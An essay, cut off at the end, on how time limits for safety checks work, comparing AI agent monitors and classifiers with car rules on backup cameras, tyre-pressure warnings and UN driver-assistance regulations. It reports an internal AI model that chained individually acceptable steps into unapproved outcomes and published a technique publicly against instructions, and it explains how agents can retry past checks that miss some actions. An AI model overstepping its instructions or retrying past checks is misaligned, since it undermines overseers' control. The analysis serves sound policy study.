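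An agent that can retry after a denial has more chances to get a dangerous action past the check. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions, at least one of three independent attempts would succeed about 43% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since the classifier may give the same result each time, but the risk still grows with every retry. Anthropic therefore stops the agent after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. OpenAI's *Auto-review* gives limits of three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews.

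### Reviewing the whole session

OpenAI has also monitored its internal coding agents after they finish. According to the journalist Mark Tarre's March 2026 report, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, the system reviews each session within 30 minutes of completion and sends suspicious cases to people. In five months it covered tens of millions of sessions and produced about 1,000 moderate alerts, or roughly seven a day, many of them from deliberate tests. It flagged every case that employees had reported, but OpenAI can't yet say with confidence how many cases it misses in ordinary use.

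The 30 minutes start when the session ends. If an agent deletes the wrong folder in the first minute of a four-hour session, the review could come almost four and a half hours after the deletion. A review that late can help OpenAI restore the folder or change the agent's instructions, but it can't stop the deletion. Tarre adds that OpenAI hopes a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them. There are so few alerts that holding the suspicious actions would hardly interrupt anyone, provided the check could clear all other actions between one step and the next.

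Monitoring a whole session can catch problems that checking each action separately would miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods and sometimes took steps that looked acceptable on their own but added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run as it happens. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions when OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

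A pause during the run is partly a hold, because it prevents the next step, and partly a late signal, because the steps that made the pattern visible have already happened. That is acceptable if those steps were harmless or easy to undo. If the first of them was irreversible, it needed its own check before the agent took it.

### When waiting does harm

The equipment supplier Magna argued against an interlock for cars because a driver may sometimes have to reverse in a hurry, and some uses of AI are urgent too. If a parent asks an assistant how to help a choking child, five seconds of blank screen matter much more than they would for a question about a mild fever. Wrong advice also matters more, so showing unchecked text isn't obviously better. A sensible design would show standard first-aid instructions that people had approved in advance, and hold only what the model adds until it has been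 checked.

One danger of making an agent wait is that it may stop halfway through a task. If it takes a shop's website offline to move the customer database, and the check then holds its next command for approval, the shop stays closed during the wait. It would be safer to check the whole plan before the agent takes the site offline, or at least to make sure it can restore the site without further approval. People also seem to read plans more carefully than individual commands.

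An agent may also need to act quickly to limit damage that is already under way. If a payment system starts charging customers twice, the agent should probably switch it off and tell someone, because switching it back on is easy. The right choice is much less clear when the quick action can't be undone, such as deleting old records because a full disk is about to crash the system. No length of delay makes that situation safe, so the owner needs either a person on call or a larger disk.

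### Choosing between a hold and a warning

The considerations so far fit into one comparison. Suppose the same check could either hold an answer or show a warning when it finishes. Both designs catch the same errors, but the hold also protects people who would have acted before the warning appeared. A hold is worth it if

*p* × *d* × *E* × *L* > *c* × *t* + *f* × *B*

On the left, *p* is the probability that an answer is harmful, *d* is the share of harmful answers the check catches, *E* is the exposed share under the warning design, and *L* is the loss that nobody can undo afterwards. On the right, *c* is the cost of waiting one second, *t* is the length of the wait, *f* is the false alarm rate, and *B* is the extra cost of wrongly withholding a good answer instead of wrongly putting a warning on it. (The formula treats nearly all answers as harmless, which is reasonable when *p* is small.)

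The numbers in this example, about medicine doses for children, are invented but plausible. One answer in 10,000 is harmful, the check catches 90% of these, and 30% of parents would act on an answer before a later warning reached them. The check takes three seconds, people's time is worth $20 an hour, 1% of good answers trigger a false alarm, and losing a good answer costs $1. Holding each answer until the check finishes therefore costs 1.7 cents for waiting plus 1 cent for false alarms. This is worth it if acting on a harmful answer would cause a loss of more than about $1,000, and a serious overdose in a toddler is far worse than that. A rude word in a limerick does less harm than that, so an assistant can stream limericks without waiting for the check.

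The estimate of *p* could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but this often won't change the decision. That is because the losses vary by many orders of magnitude, from a typing error to a company's deleted database, while the harm from a few seconds' delay usually varies much less. The formula is least useful for cases in the middle, so measuring the exposed share would help most there.

For agents, the comparison usually favours holding the action until the check finishes. Without a hold, the agent acts as soon as it decides to, so *E* is close to 1. An automated check also delays the agent rather than a person, so *c* is small, at least when the task isn't urgent. The decision then depends mostly on the loss *L*, which is low when the user can easily undo the action. An agent can therefore edit files without waiting if the user has saved an earlier version, but a command that would overwrite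 unsaved work should wait because the user can't undo it. Claude Code's classifier now receives the project's current state before it evaluates a command that could discard unsaved changes.

Actions that other people can see are often harder to undo than they look. During a test, the long-running OpenAI model published a technique for training small language models on the public code-sharing site GitHub, although it had been told to post the results only in the company's internal chat. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several people had already seen the technique and used it in a public contest. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did little apparent harm, but it would have been just as permanent if the submission had contained a password or a patient's records.

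### When no verdict arrives

Any hold needs a default for when the check times out or no person answers. The system can release the answer or action anyway, refuse it, or pass the decision to someone else. Releasing it lets work continue, but the hold has then added a delay without providing any protection. It also gives attackers a reason to slow the check, for example by flooding it with requests.

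A timeout says little about whether the action is dangerous. OpenAI's software reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove that an action is unsafe. It doesn't prove that the action is safe either. If the check tends to be slow on ambiguous cases, the ones that time out are riskier than average. Releasing them makes sense only if

*q* × *L* < *B*

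where *q* is the probability of harm among the cases that time out, and *B* is now the whole cost of refusing a harmless one. If one timed-out action in 1,000 is harmful and a needless refusal costs $1, the system should refuse whenever the possible loss is more than $1,000. For irreversible actions with serious consequences, silence should therefore never count as approval.

Anthropic's defaults mostly follow this principle. When a developer runs Claude Code unattended with permission checks switched off, a few actions, such as deleting critical folders, still need a person's approval. The software denies these actions because nobody is there to approve them, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. An unattended run that uses the automated check instead ends after too many denials.

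If the automated check is unavailable when a session starts, Claude Code asks the user instead. Anthropic's figures suggest this may replace the check with people who catch far fewer dangerous commands, even though asking looks stricter. Asking is safer if prompts are rare enough that people still read them, or if the prompt explains why it has appeared. For example, someone who learns that the check has just blocked three similar commands has a good reason to look at the fourth. During a long outage, when every command produces a prompt, it may be better to refuse serious actions until the check is working again.

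Someone waiting for an answer also needs to know what a delay or refusal means. OpenAI tells users in *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* that a notice about an extra check doesn't by itself mean they have broken the rules, and that they needn't do anything while it runs. A timeout message should tell the parent that the assistant couldn't check the dose and that a pharmacist can. If the dose is just left blank, the parent might turn to another chatbot that doesn't check.

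An agent that gets no answer can often save its work, finish the parts that don't depend on the decision, and leave the request open. Waiting is harder for an automated car whose driver ignores a request to take over, because the car is still moving. Approval may also come hours later, when the facts have changed. If the agent proposes deleting a folder at 11 p.m. and the user agrees at 8 a.m., a colleague may have added files overnight. The system should therefore check the action again just before running it, and ask the user again if the folder has changed since the request.

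## Can a time limit lock in weaker designs?

A time limit can lock in weaker designs if it is so tight that it excludes better but slower ones, or so loose that suppliers have no reason to improve. It can also do so if it times the wrong event, because a supplier can then comply with a quick signal that tells people very little.

A time limit is a *performance standard*, which sets what a product must achieve, whereas a *design standard* prescribes how to build it. For example, the US backup camera rule doesn't mandate any specific technology, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Finalizes Rule Requiring New Vehicles to Possess Rear Visibility Technology*, although the law firm expected most or all carmakers to use cameras. A regulator that sets a performance standard doesn't have to pick the best design or rewrite the rule whenever a new design appears. But it still needs to know a good deal about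 the designs, because the number in the standard determines which ones companies may sell.

### The mirror displays that the camera rule kept legal

NHTSA set the camera limit at two seconds partly so that displays built into the rearview mirror could comply. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much better those displays were and how many drivers got one.

*Efficacy and Usage Patterns for Three Types of Rearview Camera Displays* (Kim, Rauschenberger and colleagues, 2012) compared a mirror display, a small dashboard screen, a large navigation screen and no display. On a closed course, drivers who had never owned a car with a backup camera parked between vehicles, backed down a driveway and backed out of a garage, and an obstacle appeared behind them. Any display greatly improved their chances of avoiding it. Drivers used the mirror display most and the large screen least, and using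 a display did little to reduce how much they looked at their ordinary mirrors.

However, drivers avoided more obstacles with either the mirror or the small dashboard screen than with the large one, so a limit that ruled out mirror displays would still have left carmakers a good alternative. The drivers were also new to cameras, and someone who has owned a car with a large screen for years may look at it more.

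The mirror maker Gentex seems to have thought it could meet the limit. Its *Rear Camera Display Update* (2011) listed two seconds among the proposed requirements and presented the mirrors as the company's solution to them. Gentex expected the top 15 to 20% of the market to show the image mainly on navigation screens. It hoped to sell mirrors to the rest, but expected growing competition from other screens.

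Carmakers came to prefer the competing design, a screen in the centre console. Gentex shipped about 1.6 million of these mirrors in 2012, assuming the figure in its *Form 10-K* is missing a digit, as it seems to be. By then, about a year before NHTSA published the final rule, four of Gentex's customers had already chosen the centre screen as the main place for the image. By 2026, nearly every carmaker showed the image there, according to Motor1's *The Screenification Of Cars Is Creating A New Problem* (2026).

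Cost probably explains much of the change. NHTSA estimated that the technology would cost about $45 for a car with a suitable screen and $142 for one that needs a screen, as reported in Gardner Web's *U.S. Mandates Rearview Cameras*. Touchscreens went from just over half of new US cars in 2014 to nearly all of them by 2026, and a carmaker that has paid for one has little reason to buy a second screen for the mirror. Since 2015, Gentex has sold a different product in volume, a mirror that shows live video of the view behind the car. Gentex (2026) describes its reversing feature as complementing the backup camera.

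The two-second limit kept mirror displays legal, but carmakers mostly dropped them anyway. A one-second limit might have removed them a few years earlier. The extra second also applied to every car, including those whose screens could easily have been faster. NHTSA could have seen the first signs of the shift in Gentex's filing, though not how far it would go. A regulator that loosens a limit to protect a slower design should look for evidence that the design works better and that companies will keep selling it.

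The large centre screen became standard even though drivers in the 2012 study did worse with it, though a navigation screen from 2012 is a poor guide to a modern one. The large screen also brought new faults. Motor1 counted roughly 30 active recalls involving displays in 2026, affecting about 3.8 million US vehicles, and many of the camera problems came from the software that connects the camera to the screen. If this is lock-in, it happened because sharing one screen was cheap, and a different time limit might not have prevented it.

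### Tyre-pressure warnings and the weaker option

A US lawsuit over tyre-pressure warnings included a clear argument that a loose rule discourages improvement. After Ford and Bridgestone/Firestone recalled more than 14 million tyres in 2000, Congress required new vehicles to warn the driver "when a tire is significantly under inflated". Carmakers had two main options. A *direct* system has a pressure sensor in each wheel. An *indirect* system detects a soft tyre through the anti-lock brakes' wheel-speed sensors, because the tyre's slightly smaller radius makes it turn faster.

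Most indirect systems added the speeds of diagonally opposite wheels and compared the two totals:

signal = ((right front + left rear) − (left front + right rear)) / average wheel speed

If only the right front wheel turns 1% faster than the others, the signal is about 0.01. If both front tyres are equally soft, the two totals rise by the same amount and the signal is zero. The same happens if both tyres on one side are soft, or all four. These combinations are common. From a survey of some 10,000 vehicles, NHTSA estimated that indirect systems would have warned of only about half of the cases of significant under-inflation it found, while direct systems would have warned of all of them.

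In 2002, NHTSA gave carmakers a choice during a three-year phase-in. They could install a system that detected any combination of soft tyres once the pressure was 25% too low, or one that only had to detect a single soft tyre once its pressure was 30% too low. NHTSA estimated that requiring the better system would prevent 124 deaths a year, compared with 79 if it allowed both. The better system would cost less than $10 more per vehicle. NHTSA defended the weaker option partly by saying it would give manufacturers time to improve indirect systems.

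The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument and threw out the rule in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta* (2003). The court accepted that the weaker option might permit innovation, but objected that "it also permits stagnation", since carmakers could put existing indirect systems in every new car without improving them. NHTSA had also considered how indirect systems might get better but ignored the possibility that a strict rule would push manufacturers to make direct systems cheaper.

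The ruling was about what a system must detect, and the judges assessed NHTSA's reasons, not carmakers' behavior. The argument also applies to time limits, but stagnation matters less when a faster warning would bring little benefit, as in NHTSA's next attempt.

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Tire Pressure Monitoring Systems; Controls and Displays* (2005) requires a system that covers all four tyres and turns on a warning light within 20 minutes of driving. NHTSA had proposed 10 minutes. Public Citizen, one of the groups behind the lawsuit, wanted one minute because direct systems could meet that limit, and complained that NHTSA had weakened the requirement to accommodate more manufacturers. Volkswagen and Audi wanted up to an hour.

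NHTSA defended the 20-minute limit mainly by arguing that the wait does little harm. According to the tyre industry, about 85% of pressure losses are slow and take hours, weeks or months. A tyre leaking that slowly is not much more dangerous after 20 minutes of driving than after one. NHTSA had also run various fully loaded, under-inflated tyres at 75 mph for 90 minutes, and none failed. But it refused to allow more than 20 minutes, because a nail can let the air out faster. Three-quarters of commuters also travel for 30 minutes or less, so many drivers might finish their trips without a warning if the limit were longer.

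The longer limit was also meant to keep more kinds of system on the market. Hyundai said that even a direct system might take three minutes to deliver a reading and need several readings to be sure. Most indirect systems still couldn't detect four soft tyres within 20 minutes, although NHTSA knew of at least one that could. The 20-minute limit was therefore much longer than the fastest direct systems needed, but too short for most indirect ones.

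NHTSA encouraged manufacturers to give the warning sooner, but the rule doesn't reward those who do. For slow leaks, this probably reduces safety only slightly. A loose limit does more harm when many people act after a signal could have appeared but before the rule requires it. Examples include drivers who start reversing between one and two seconds after selecting reverse, and parents who act on a dose as soon as they see it.

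### Three hours to remove a post

India's rules for online platforms show how a time limit can reward speed without rewarding good decisions. In February 2026, the government cut the time platforms have to comply with a government or court directive from 36 hours to three, according to Onmanorama's *India tightens rules on AI content, orders 3-hour takedown of flagged posts* (2026). The deadline covers unlawful content in general, including material made with AI, as Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) explains.

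The three-hour limit runs from when the platform receives the notice to when it removes the content. A platform that removes a video after two hours has met the deadline, even if the video was fake and had already been online for a week, or if the notice was a mistake and the video was satire. The limit doesn't measure how many people saw the video beforehand or whether anyone at the platform considered the case properly.

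When many notices arrive together, a short deadline can leave too little time to consider each one properly. Suppose a platform receives 300 notices at once and has ten reviewers, who each need 15 minutes per notice. Reviewing them all takes seven and a half hours, which the old deadline easily allowed. In three hours, the reviewers can finish only 120. The platform must then miss the deadline for the other 180 or remove those posts without review, and if it is penalized only for being late, it will remove them. SabrangIndia's *Synthetic Content, Three-Hour Compliance and the Risk of Over-Removal* (2026) raises this concern about over-removal and also questions about due process.

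It is harder to say whether the deadline also pushes platforms towards automatic filters. *Three Hours To Comply* (Gaikwad and Mishra, 2026) argues that the amendments as a whole move India from reactive moderation towards "proactive algorithmic governance", but it interprets the rules and does not measure what platforms did. Other parts of the amendments also deal with filtering. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) lists new duties to detect material proactively, and Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* (2026) says that platforms must implement filtering technology. If platforms filter more after February 2026, they may be doing so to comply with those duties.

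The deadline may have little effect on whether platforms filter posts in advance. If a notice identifies a particular post, the platform can comply by having someone on duty at night to remove it. A filter would help mainly by finding copies or by removing posts before anyone sends a notice. The deadline therefore seems more likely to encourage removal without review than filtering. Researchers could test this by comparing how often platforms later restore posts removed under the three-hour deadline and under the old one.

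### Small classifiers and monitors that reason

All three kinds of lock-in could affect AI systems, although this is an inference from the earlier cases and from how the checks work. A tight time limit on the final verdict would favour small classifiers over monitors that reason or look up a dose before judging. If the rule does not cap errors, suppliers have to use the classifier however many wrong doses it misses.

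A slower check may not be better in every respect. In Anthropic's automated check for coding agents, the slower second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through. A regulator should therefore find out which errors a slower monitor reduces, and by how much, before loosening a time limit to allow it.

Starting the clock at the right event can avoid much of the problem. A ten-second check can't meet a five-second limit that starts with the parent's question. But if the limit starts when the parent can first see the dose, the supplier can hold the dose back until the check has finished, then show any correction with the dose or in its place. The rule then prohibits only showing the dose before a slow check has finished, which is what puts the child at risk.

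A loose limit could hold back improvement for longer in AI than in many other products, because customers rarely notice a late warning. Suppliers compete on how quickly an assistant starts answering, since customers notice that delay, but few people get enough warnings to know whether they take three seconds or twenty. General Motors told NHTSA that it knew of no complaints about the 25 minutes of driving its cars needed to detect a fault in the tyre-pressure system. But a driver can't tell that a fault light is late without knowing when the fault began.

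If the limit applies to the first signal of any kind, a supplier can meet it with a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice can appear instantly, but because it appears under every answer, it gives a parent no more reason to doubt a wrong dose than a right one. Refusing every question about medicine would be just as quick, but it would also withhold the good answers.

A quick but weak check can do harm if people rely on it. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit described a survey in which 65% of drivers said they would be much less concerned with maintaining their tyre pressure if their car had a monitoring system. If that system missed half of the cases of low pressure, some of those drivers could end up less safe than before. Similarly, a parent who would otherwise have read the label on the bottle might not do so after seeing a green tick from a poor classifier.

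### Do firm limits force progress?

Adjusting a limit to suit existing designs can let the industry set its own standard. The US Supreme Court had warned against this in an earlier case about car safety. The Court of Appeals quoted its view that safety standards need not depend on current technology and can be "technology-forcing", meaning that they push manufacturers to develop better designs. On this view, a regulator faced with a slow mirror display or a slow monitor should set a strict limit, allow some time to comply, and expect the manufacturer to make the product faster.

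The history of tyre-pressure systems gives this view some support. In 2001, NHTSA found that no existing indirect system could meet either of its proposed standards. By 2005, after the court had removed the weaker option, at least one indirect system could detect four soft tyres within 20 minutes. The prospect of a strict rule may have prompted the improvement. But several companies had told NHTSA before the ruling that they could improve indirect systems, so the same progress might have happened under the weaker option.

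The tyre standard also specified what the system had to detect, so a manufacturer couldn't make its warning faster by ignoring two of the tyres. A time limit on an AI check has no such safeguard unless the regulator adds one. The easiest way to speed up a classifier that waits for 80 tokens is to make it judge after 20, and a test that measures only latency won't reveal the extra mistakes. A firm limit can force real progress only if the rule also caps misses and false alarms on a suitable set of cases.

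Even then, engineering can't remove every delay. US radio rules require tyre-pressure sensors to pause between transmissions, and no monitor can check a dose that the model hasn't written yet. A time limit shorter than such unavoidable delays would only force suppliers to guess or stop offering the answer.

### Separate limits for a provisional and a final signal

A rule could set one limit for a quick provisional signal and another for the final verdict. For example, an assistant might have to mark a dose as "being checked" as soon as it appears, and confirm or correct it within 15 seconds. The supplier could then use a fast classifier to find the doses and a slower monitor to check them, instead of having to choose one or the other.

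The provisional mark would have to appear only next to specific details, such as a dose, to give the parent a reason to wait. People will probably ignore it if it appears on every answer. The regulator would also have to enforce the second limit as strictly as the first, or a supplier could leave the mark in place and never finish the check.

The tyre standard already distinguishes a warning from a failure to check. Besides the low-pressure light, it requires a malfunction signal if the system can't monitor the tyres, for example because the owner has fitted an incompatible replacement. A manufacturer may use the same light for both, but the light must then flash for 60 to 90 seconds to indicate a malfunction. A chat assistant needs the same distinction when its check of a dose times out.

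### Stricter limits for more serious cases

Another option is to set a shorter limit where a late signal would do more harm. BMW proposed this for tyre-pressure warnings. It wanted to keep the 10-minute limit when one tyre was soft, since the cause might be a nail, but allow 90 minutes when several were soft, since they had probably lost air slowly over months. NHTSA chose 20 minutes for both.

BMW's reasoning was sensible, but it also suited slower technology. Sumitomo, which asked for a similar division, said a system would need at least 30 minutes to detect several soft tyres. When a company argues that the cases its product handles slowly are less urgent, the regulator should ask for evidence.

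For AI, a time limit has to apply to a category that can be recognised before the check finishes. A short limit for "dangerous answers" is circular, because the check is meant to determine whether an answer is dangerous. A number followed by "ml", a payment or a command that deletes files is easy to recognise beforehand. Such categories will include many harmless cases, but they make it harder for the supplier to classify an awkward case as minor.

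### Phasing in a stricter limit

A phase-in lets a regulator set a stricter final limit than the industry could meet at once. Under the 2005 tyre rule, 20% of each large manufacturer's vehicles had to comply in the first year, 70% in the second and all of them after that. Manufacturers that complied early could count the extra vehicles towards later requirements. NHTSA refused to drop the first-year requirement because it estimated that doing so would lead to 24 more deaths and 1,675 more injuries.

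The Court of Appeals had upheld the earlier three-year phase-in, even though the court rejected the weaker option. NHTSA doubted that suppliers could immediately make enough systems for 16 million vehicles a year, and the court found that concern reasonable. A temporary shortage of parts is a good reason to require the system in fewer cars at first, but it doesn't justify selling cars with a system that misses half the problems.

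AI suppliers can update software much faster than carmakers can redesign a dashboard, so they would rarely need years to comply. A phase-in might instead start with a few categories, such as medicine doses and irreversible commands. It could also gradually raise the share of signals that must meet the limit, for example from 90% to 99%, provided the regulator checks that suppliers aren't leaving the most serious cases among the signals that don't have to meet it.

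### Reviewing the limit

A regulator can also schedule a review, but much depends on what happens if the review is late or inconclusive. NHTSA's draft of the 2002 tyre rule would have ended the weaker option in 2006. In the final version, NHTSA instead promised to decide by March 2005 whether to end it. NHTSA said it tentatively preferred the stricter standard, but that new information might justify keeping the weaker one. A carmaker that used cheap indirect systems therefore had a reason to wait and argue for an extension.

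A stricter limit that takes effect automatically, unless the regulator publishes evidence for a delay, would give that carmaker a reason to start work. The retailer The Tire Rack suggested something similar in its comments on the 2005 rule. To encourage better technology, it wanted the rule to reduce, in steps, how much pressure a tyre could lose before the warning. For AI, each step should also depend on error rates, because each stricter limit could otherwise make checks less accurate.

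The backup camera limit is still two seconds, although the mirror displays that helped justify it have almost disappeared. A review might have found that centre screens could meet a shorter limit, or that they need the full two seconds to start up. To find out, NHTSA would have to measure how quickly the image appears in cars now on sale. A regulator of AI warnings would need similar data from suppliers, and more often, because a model and its checks can change several times a year.

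## What time limits do rules for AI systems set today?

UN rules for cars that partly drive themselves limit how long an automated system may take to warn the person overseeing it. The driver is in much the same position as an AI agent's supervisor, because the car keeps moving whether or not the driver is paying attention. Some rules set limits in seconds, while others require only enough time and leave the manufacturer to show what is enough.

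### When the driver looks away

UN Regulation No. 171 covers *driver control assistance systems*, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver remains responsible. The original text, published on EUR-Lex, requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver looks away for five seconds at more than 10 km/h, the car must show a request to look back, normally with a sound or vibration. It must make the request more insistent within another three seconds. Within five seconds after that, it must tell the driver to take control immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must start bringing itself to a safe stop within ten seconds of first making the request more insistent.

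A driver who lets go of the wheel gets more time, especially if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road. The table adds up the longest intervals the regulation allows.

| Latest time for each step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel | Hands off, eyes on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s | 10 s |
| More insistent request | 8 s | 15 s | 20 s |
| Alert to take control immediately | 13 s | No separate limit | No separate limit |
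| Car starts its response to an unavailable driver | 18 s | 25 s | 30 s |

Manufacturers may warn sooner or skip straight to a later step. They may also delay one warning while another is active.

At 130 km/h, a car can cover about 180 metres before it must first ask the driver to look back at the road, and 650 metres before it must begin its emergency response. At 30 km/h, the distances are 42 and 150 metres. The time limits are the same at both speeds, so a faster car can travel much further with an inattentive driver. If a hazard appears in the first five seconds, the driver may be looking at a phone and the car is not yet required to give a warning.

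A shorter limit would catch some of these drivers but would also interrupt harmless glances. Under the regulation, the dashboard isn't part of the view needed for driving, so a driver who checks the speed for 1.5 seconds counts as looking away and would get a warning if the limit were one second. Drivers might start ignoring the warnings, as users of coding agents seem to do with frequent permission prompts.

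The clock resets once a driver has looked back for long enough to count as attentive again. How long that takes depends on the situation, but it must be at least 0.2 seconds. If a manufacturer used that minimum everywhere, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, look back for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96% of the time looking away without ever reaching the five-second limit. The regulation therefore requires manufacturers to deal with repeated short glances, but lets them choose the exact method, such as warning at once or requiring a longer look back.

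Unlike the backup camera rule, Regulation 171 requires the car to check whether the signal worked. A request to look back at the road, or an alert to take control, is complete only when the driver does so. A coding agent could similarly pause until its user responds to an alert. A chat assistant usually can't tell whether a parent has put down the syringe, so it has more reason to withhold a doubtful dose in the first place.

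If a driver's prolonged inattention triggers the emergency response more than once, the car must also lock the driver out of the system until the next start. This gives the driver a reason to respond to the warnings, whereas someone who approves a coding agent's requests without reading them usually just finishes sooner.

### When the road sets the deadline

Regulation 171 is less exact about hazards. If the car is approaching a situation its system can't handle, it must tell the driver with "appropriate lead time". The driver must also be able to control the car safely if the system fails, allowing for reaction time. These provisions don't set a number of seconds, but manufacturers must explain to the authority that approves the vehicle how they meet these requirements.

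A single number would be hard to choose, because the time available depends on how far ahead the car detects the problem and how fast it is moving. Suppose the car must be able to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond. If it detects the problem at distance *D*, travels at speed *v* and can brake at rate *a*, then

time for the driver = *D* / *v* − *v* / (2 × *a*)

The first term is the time until the car would reach the problem at its current speed. The second accounts for its stopping distance. If a car travelling at 100 km/h is to brake gently, at 2 metres per second squared, detecting roadworks 300 metres away leaves the driver 3.9 seconds before the car must start braking. Detecting them at 500 metres leaves 11 seconds. At 60 km/h, detecting them at 300 metres leaves almost 14 seconds.

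The car in the first case could not give ten seconds' notice, so a rule requiring it would force the manufacturer to lower the car's speed, improve its sensors or make it brake harder. That might be a good outcome, but the regulator would have to decide whether the extra notice was worth a slower journey or more expensive sensors. The words "appropriate lead time" leave much of that decision to the manufacturer and the approving authority.

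Lead time is irrelevant if the car can't detect the problem. For such cases, the regulation separately requires manufacturers to list the known limits that their system can't detect and satisfy the authority that this doesn't make the system unsafe. An equivalent rule for a medicine assistant would require the supplier to declare which dosing errors its check can't recognise and how quickly it reports the others.

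### Allowing for the driver behind

Under Regulation 171, a car that changes lanes automatically must normally indicate for at least three seconds first. It must also leave enough room for a vehicle approaching from behind to stay at least one second's travel away without braking harder than 3 metres per second squared. The regulation bases this minimum distance on an assumption about how quickly people react.

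The calculation gives the driver behind either 0.4 or 1.4 seconds after the manoeuvre starts before having to brake. The shorter time applies only if the car has already been moving sideways for at least one second while its sensors had a full view of the approaching vehicle. Presumably, the driver behind could see the movement and use that second to react. With that second included, the shorter time also comes to 1.4 seconds.

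If the approaching vehicle is faster by *d*, the car changing lanes travels at *v*, and *A* is the reaction time allowed after the manoeuvre starts, the requirement works out as

minimum gap = *d* × *A* + *d*² / (2 × 3) + *v* × 1

When a car is travelling at 100 km/h and another vehicle approaches at 130 km/h, the minimum gap is about 43 metres with the shorter reaction time and 51 metres with the longer one. A car that gives one second less of visible warning therefore needs about 8 metres more space. This is a useful way to write a time limit because a manufacturer can't give people less time to react without adding protection elsewhere.

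The assumed reaction time still has to be realistic. A driver behind who takes three seconds to notice the car changing lanes would have to brake harder or end up closer than the rule is meant to allow. That driver also never agreed to oversee the system and may not know the car is steering itself.

### Asking permission or giving notice

Some assistance systems propose a manoeuvre, such as overtaking, and wait for the driver to confirm it. If the driver doesn't answer, the original Regulation 171 requires a hold, meaning the car must not start the manoeuvre. Even after the driver confirms, the car may start it only if the reason for the manoeuvre still exists and the path is clear. Either can change within a second or two on a motorway.

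The original text also says that the driver should receive information at least three seconds before the car starts a manoeuvre without confirmation, "where possible", but it left most of the detailed requirements for such manoeuvres for later. The United Nations has since amended the regulation (United Nations, 2025), and in January 2026 a UN working party endorsed broader rules that allow manoeuvres without explicit confirmation. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door* (2026), by the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), these include overtaking with hands off the wheel on motorways and with hands on the wheel on all types of road. ETSC considers this technology risky.

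The change can allow a car to overtake after giving notice, instead of waiting for the driver to confirm. A distracted driver who does nothing then no longer prevents the car from overtaking. To prevent it, the driver has to notice the plan, decide that it is a mistake and stop it in time. If the newer rules keep the three-second notice, a car at 130 km/h covers about 108 metres in that time.

The original text offers some protection, since the car is not allowed to start a manoeuvre while it detects that the driver is disengaged. But a driver could miss most of a three-second notice and look up just before it ends. The car might then treat the driver as attentive, depending on how long the manufacturer requires the driver to look back, even though the driver has almost no time left to object. A rule could prevent this by counting only the part of the notice when the driver is watching.

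Even a rule that requires confirmation may do little for a driver who confirms automatically.

### Taking back the driving

An automated lane-keeping system does more of the driving, so the driver may be doing something else when they have to take over. The car alerts them with a *transition demand*, usually called a takeover request. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the approval rules for these systems. It is published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum for international vehicle rules.

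According to a UNECE amendment to the regulation, the car must suspend anything unrelated to driving that the driver is doing on its screens as soon as it issues the takeover request. This removes one likely cause of delay, though it doesn't stop a film on the driver's own phone. A chat assistant could similarly hide a dose when it displays a correction, so that the parent doesn't have to notice the correction beside an answer that still looks usable.

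Regulation 157 has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record. An amended series took effect in January 2023. The working party adopted further changes in September 2026, including clearer requirements for activating the system in different territories, according to the document list on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

### The new rules for automated driving

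In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two versions because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. One is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries must incorporate into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which one country's approval of a vehicle can count in others.

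The forum's vote did not bring Regulation 185 into force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will then count as adopted and take effect immediately. The earliest likely date is therefore the end of January 2027.

The United States takes part in the other agreement. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) says that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the global regulation, and may give written notice if it can't. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027. American carmakers therefore can't assume that the UN vote will lead to a binding federal time limit for takeover requests like the one the backup camera rule set for camera images.

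The new rules distinguish between systems that need a person ready to take over and systems that don't. *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the car-industry supplier AUTOCRYPT, explains that the first kind must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safer state, which the rules call a *mitigated risk condition*.

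These rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a *safety case* (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe) than on pass-or-fail tests. A co-chair of the drafting group described them this way in a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026).

A safety case suits takeover requests because the available time varies greatly with speed and distance. It also reduces the danger of lock-in, since a manufacturer can use a better method without persuading the regulator to change a time limit. But two manufacturers could justify quite different takeover times on the same road, and an authority would need considerable expertise to tell which argument was sound. A two-second camera limit is much easier to enforce, as the Tesla recalls showed.

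Officials are already working to interpret the rules more consistently. GlobalAutoRegs lists a guidance document, prepared for a November 2026 meeting, on how the system should interact with its user. In a separate series of workshops that began in October, authorities and companies compare how they apply the rules.

Monitoring cars in use can reveal that drivers regularly respond too late, but only after some have done so. Under the original Regulation 171, manufacturers must notify the authority "as soon as practical" when they learn of a safety-critical event. That deadline starts after the event, so it can only help improve later warnings.

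### Proposals to make handovers safer

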